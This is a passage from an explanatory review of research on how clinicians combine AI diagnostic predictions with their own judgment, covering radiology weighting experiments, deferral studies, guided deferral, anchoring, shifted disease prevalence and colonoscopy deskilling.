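The average combines two opposite effects. Predictions improved radiologists' performance when the model was confident that a finding was absent, and worsened it when the model was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and worsened the performance of those who were already confident that a finding was absent. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average with more information, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly.

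### Giving the model too little weight

To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

ln(final odds) = b × ln(model's likelihood ratio) + d × ln(radiologist's own odds).

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the model's output is among patients with the finding than among those without it. An ideal reader has b = d = 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the model's evidence far less weight than their own.

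Suppose a radiologist estimates a 20% chance that a patient has a finding, and the model's output is 16 times as common among patients with the finding as among those without it. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds should rise from 0.25 to 4, which is a probability of 80%. With b at 0.26 and d at 1, the odds only double, and the radiologist's estimate rises to 34%.

This mistake wastes information, but it can't make a decision worse than it would have been without the model. The radiologist's estimate moves in the right direction, but too little. If the move is still large enough to change the radiologist's decision, an ideal reader would have made the same change.

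### Treating shared evidence as new

The second mistake can do harm. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists updated their estimates as if the model's prediction were independent of their own reading. But the radiologist and the model look at the same X-ray, so much of what the model detects is already part of the radiologist's estimate. The merging formula in the lymph-node example also assumes independence.

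An invented group of 1,000 patients shows what can go wrong.

| | With the finding | Without it | Share with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Model gives 20% | 30 | 120 | 20% |
| Radiologist is suspicious | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Both | 20 | 90 | 18% |

A radiologist who finds an X-ray suspicious starts at 40%, and the last row shows that a model prediction of 20% should lower that estimate to 18%. This is because the model usually gives a higher figure when the radiologist is suspicious and the finding is really there. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence would instead raise the estimate to 60%, because 20% is twice the average rate and has a likelihood ratio of (30/100)/(120/900) = 2.25 on its own.

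With the low weight of 0.26, the radiologist moves only from 40% to about 45%. Giving the model too little weight limits the damage from ignoring shared evidence. Telling radiologists to trust the model more would therefore make this case worse, unless they also learned to allow for that shared evidence.

The experimental data show the same pattern. When the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although an ideal reader would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the readings by the effect expected under the theory. In about a quarter of them, the prediction should have helped, and the average error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 22.5%, treating the evidence as independent would move the estimate in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. In the remaining half, the radiologist would move the estimate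 in the right direction but perhaps too far, and the error rose by 0.032. These changes nearly cancel out, which explains why the average effect was about zero.

The exact weights are less certain than the overall result. To estimate them, the researchers had to assume that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything relevant that the radiologist and the model both saw in the image. They also did not preregister this part of the analysis. The weights describe the radiologists as a group, and 48% of them did improve with the model's help.

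### One reader or both?

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to assign cases of possible airspace opacity to the model, an unaided radiologist or a radiologist with the model's prediction. Like CoDoC, their rule uses only the model's output. They set the cost of a reading at $10 and, based on the radiologists' own recommendations, treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding.

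If a missed finding costs less than $100, the model should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the model's prediction. This policy lowers the losses from wrong decisions and saves $4.90 per case compared with having an unaided radiologist read everything. The researchers conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". Ideal readers would instead need a policy in which they use the model's prediction in about four fifths of cases when a missed finding costs $10,000.

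This conclusion applies when radiologists combine the model's prediction with their own judgment in their heads, and it doesn't rule out complementing. When the researchers used a formula to combine the unaided radiologists' estimates with the model's predictions, the AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the model alone. A hospital could collect the radiologist's answer first and then use a formula to combine it with the model's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might then answer strategically. For example, a radiologist who thinks the formula gives their opinion too little weight could exaggerate it.

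The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read deferred cases the same way they read cases in the experiment, where no gate had selected the cases. In a real system, they might know that the model had deferred a case, and knowing this could change how they read it.

### What happens when a model says it has deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of such a message on 198 non-clinicians recruited online. Each participant looked at 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, all deferred by a model, and decided whether each one contained an animal. The researchers varied whether participants learned that the model had deferred and whether they saw its prediction.

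With no message, participants were right on 58.4% of photographs. When they learned only that the model had deferred, accuracy rose to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues didn't measure effort or time, but they suggest that participants expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder.

Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the versions with and without a deferral message. Without a deferral message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, even without seeing its prediction, so correct predictions could improve fewer answers. These results support the usual design for deferral, in which the clinician doesn't see the model's answer.

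A later experiment with clinicians was less encouraging. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians in nine US states how they would treat patients described in written cases. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. Each disease needs its own treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions per case.

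Each clinician treated three patients without a model and then six with one. Half of the six cases included at least one prediction that was probably wrong. One randomly chosen group saw every prediction. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each doubtful prediction. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so they were testing how clinicians react to deferral and not how well a gate selects predictions to withhold. About 90% of the withheld predictions were wrong.

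The table covers only the decisions for which the model's prediction was doubtful.

| | No model | Doubtful prediction shown | Doubtful prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the necessary ones. After a deferral message, they missed 11 more of every 100 necessary treatments than when they worked without a model. This increase was statistically significant, although the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

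The cases without a model always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the rise. But tiredness can't explain the comparison between the two randomised groups, in which clinicians missed about as many treatments after a deferral message as after a prediction that was usually wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the disease was absent. This group had to confirm that it did not mean this before they saw any of the model's output, but they may not have kept this in mind. The diseases with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. However, the second group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the researchers didn't test this difference statistically.

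The two experiments differ in what the model withheld. In the wildlife study, it withheld its only prediction, as happens when a system defers a whole mammogram. In the clinical study, it withheld one prediction but showed others. Chest X-ray systems that decide separately whether to defer each finding would create the second situation. A hospital using such a system could hide all the predictions for an X-ray whenever the system defers any finding, though neither study tested this.

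### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The clinicians in the treatment study seem to have relied on the model too much, while the radiologists gave it too little weight. These results are compatible, because someone who gives a prediction only a quarter of the proper weight will still sometimes make an error by following it.

The choice of cases also affects the results. Jabbour and colleagues measured reliance on a set of predictions they had chosen to be mostly wrong. Even an ideal reader would have done worse on those cases after seeing the predictions, because the reader could not know how they were chosen. Bondi and colleagues chose photographs on which the model was right only half the time, after practice examples on which it was right nine times out of ten. The drops in accuracy show how much harm wrong predictions can do, but they don't prove that people trusted the model more than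 its overall record justified. To judge that, researchers need a realistic mix of right and wrong predictions, as in the radiology experiment.

### Handing over a case with guidance

A system can also offer advice on a case it defers. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, call this guided deferral. Their language model reads the written report of a spinal MRI scan and estimates the probability that a particular part of the spine is abnormally narrow. It also gives the best reason for that diagnosis and the best reason against it.

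The system calculates its confidence from the predicted probability p as 2 × |p − 0.5|, which is 0 at 50% and 1 at 0% or 100%. It defers predictions whose confidence is below a set threshold. A prediction of 60% has a confidence of 0.2 and would usually go to a person, while one of 95% has a confidence of 0.9 and would usually stay with the model. Like Chow's rule, this method ignores how well the person would do.

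The participants in the published test were 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them clinicians or specialists in spinal disorders. They answered questions on the 30 least certain of 540 model predictions. If a participant's answer differed from the model's, they saw the guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than the model did alone. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

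The test had no group that got a second chance without guidance, so some of the improvement could come from participants learning that the model disagreed and thinking again. The guidance also never appeared when a participant and the model made the same mistake. A hospital that showed guidance on every deferred case would also give clinicians uncertain predictions, which made radiologists less accurate in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

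*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) therefore uses a gate to predict whether guidance would help. The gate selects the model, an unaided radiologist or a radiologist who sees the model's output. The study used public data on 14 findings from the radiology experiment described above. Each of the three options alone was right about 92% of the time. The gate was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 92.0% for a gate without the guided option.

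This seems to contradict the evidence that assisted radiologists are rarely the best choice, but Sun and colleagues averaged several radiologists' estimates into one artificial reader, which hides individual mistakes. A gate given only the finding in question, and not the image, also reached 97.5%. It must have chosen the same option whenever it was asked about the same finding, so such a large gain is surprising. In the two larger datasets used to check the result, the guided readings were simulated. All of these tests used existing or artificial answers, so they don't show how radiologists would react to guidance on cases that a gate sent them.

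### Who gives the first opinion

When a clinician and a model both assess a case, who goes first may affect the clinician's judgment, because people tend to stay close to the first opinion they encounter, an effect called anchoring. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner.

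The physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the model's assessment before giving their own. The other group answered first, then gave their answers to the model and could revise them. In both groups, the model could also compare the two assessments. Graders who didn't know where the answers came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

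| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without the model | 75% |
| Physician first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the physician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Physicians did better with the model than without it, whether they or the model assessed the case first. The model alone scored 90%, apparently the median, according to the abstract. The difference of 3 percentage points between the two orders was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of the physician going first to 7.6 points in favour of the model going first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the model's assessment first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

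The scores without the model come from the second group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement may come from reviewing the case a second time. After consulting the model, physicians improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

The model showed the clearest evidence of anchoring. The researchers had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases where it had those answers, but in only 1 of 29 matching cases where it did not. Its second opinion was therefore not independent, which makes it less useful as a check and adds to the double counting when someone merges the two opinions.

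The trial did not measure anchoring by physicians, but Everett and colleagues, citing earlier radiology research, suspect that a model's answer is more persuasive when it comes first. Because the model outperformed the unaided physicians, staying close to its answer would have raised their scores on average, but it would do harm on cases where the model is weak. The simplest way to prevent anchoring in either direction is to record the physician's and the model's answers independently, which a merging formula also requires.

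### Deferred cases are harder

A clinician's past accuracy can be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases, partly because the gate defers the difficult ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model withheld 18 of 1,000 predictions, and 12 of those 18 would have been wrong. Of the 982 predictions it kept, only 22 were wrong.

Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. In the wildlife study, participants who did not see the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it got wrong. The volunteers who originally labelled the whole collection were individually right about 96% of the time. The gap between the two groups overstates the effect of deferral, because they were different people and the researchers included extra model errors in the test.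 Even so, 96% would have been far too high an estimate of accuracy on the deferred photographs.

In an invented example, a radiologist is right on 95% of 800 easy images and 70% of 200 difficult ones, or 90% overall. If a gate defers the 200 difficult images, the radiologist will make 60 errors on them, not the 20 that an accuracy of 90% suggests. A simulation that gives the clinician a fixed error rate makes this mistake. Replaying a radiologist's recorded readings avoids it, but assumes that radiologists would read the difficult images the same way without easy ones mixed in.

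### Disease becomes more or less common

Deferral also changes how often clinicians see disease, because models are often most confident about healthy patients. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a model for images of the digestive tract that kept only the quarter of cases it was most certain about. Among these, it correctly cleared 98.5% of the normal images but detected only 61.1% of the abnormal ones. The researchers conclude that the model mainly identifies normal cases with high confidence and that experts must find most of the remaining abnormalities.

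Disease can also be less common among deferred cases than among all patients. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Classification of Adamantinomatous Craniopharyngioma from Preoperative MRI* tested a model for identifying one type of brain tumour. About half of the 35 test patients did not have that type, compared with 10 of the 12 for whom the model withheld a prediction. The proportions are uncertain with so few patients, but they show that a hospital can't assume disease will be more common among deferred cases.

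The same sign indicates a higher probability of disease in a group where the disease is more common. Suppose a shadow on a mammogram is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If 0.6% of the women have cancer, the shadow raises the probability to about 6%. If 2% have cancer, it raises the probability to about 17%. A radiologist who has learned from ordinary screening when to recall a woman should therefore recall more readily among deferred cases, and needs to know that cancer is more common among them.

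In the Spanish screening trial, cancer was about three times as common among the examinations that radiologists still read, and they recalled a much larger share of those women. But the radiologists also had the model's support, and those images looked more suspicious. To isolate the effect of disease frequency, researchers would have to show clinicians the same images in sets with different proportions of disease.

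### Routine practice disappears

Clinicians who no longer see routine cases may lose skills they need for the difficult ones. The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for marking possible polyps. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

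A drop of this size is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the study can't establish that the software caused it. The researchers compared different patients at different times, and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in total after introducing it, so a heavier workload could have lowered detection. Three months is too short to show whether the decline would last, and the doctors were all experienced, so the results may not apply to trainees.

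The study also tested assistance rather than deferral. The doctors still performed every examination and may have come to depend on the software's marks. A deferral system would remove the easy cases but leave clinicians to read the rest without help, which could preserve some skills and weaken others. The random sample of cases that Alves and colleagues proposed for comparing readers fairly would also keep clinicians in practice on routine cases and let a hospital notice if their accuracy began to fall.
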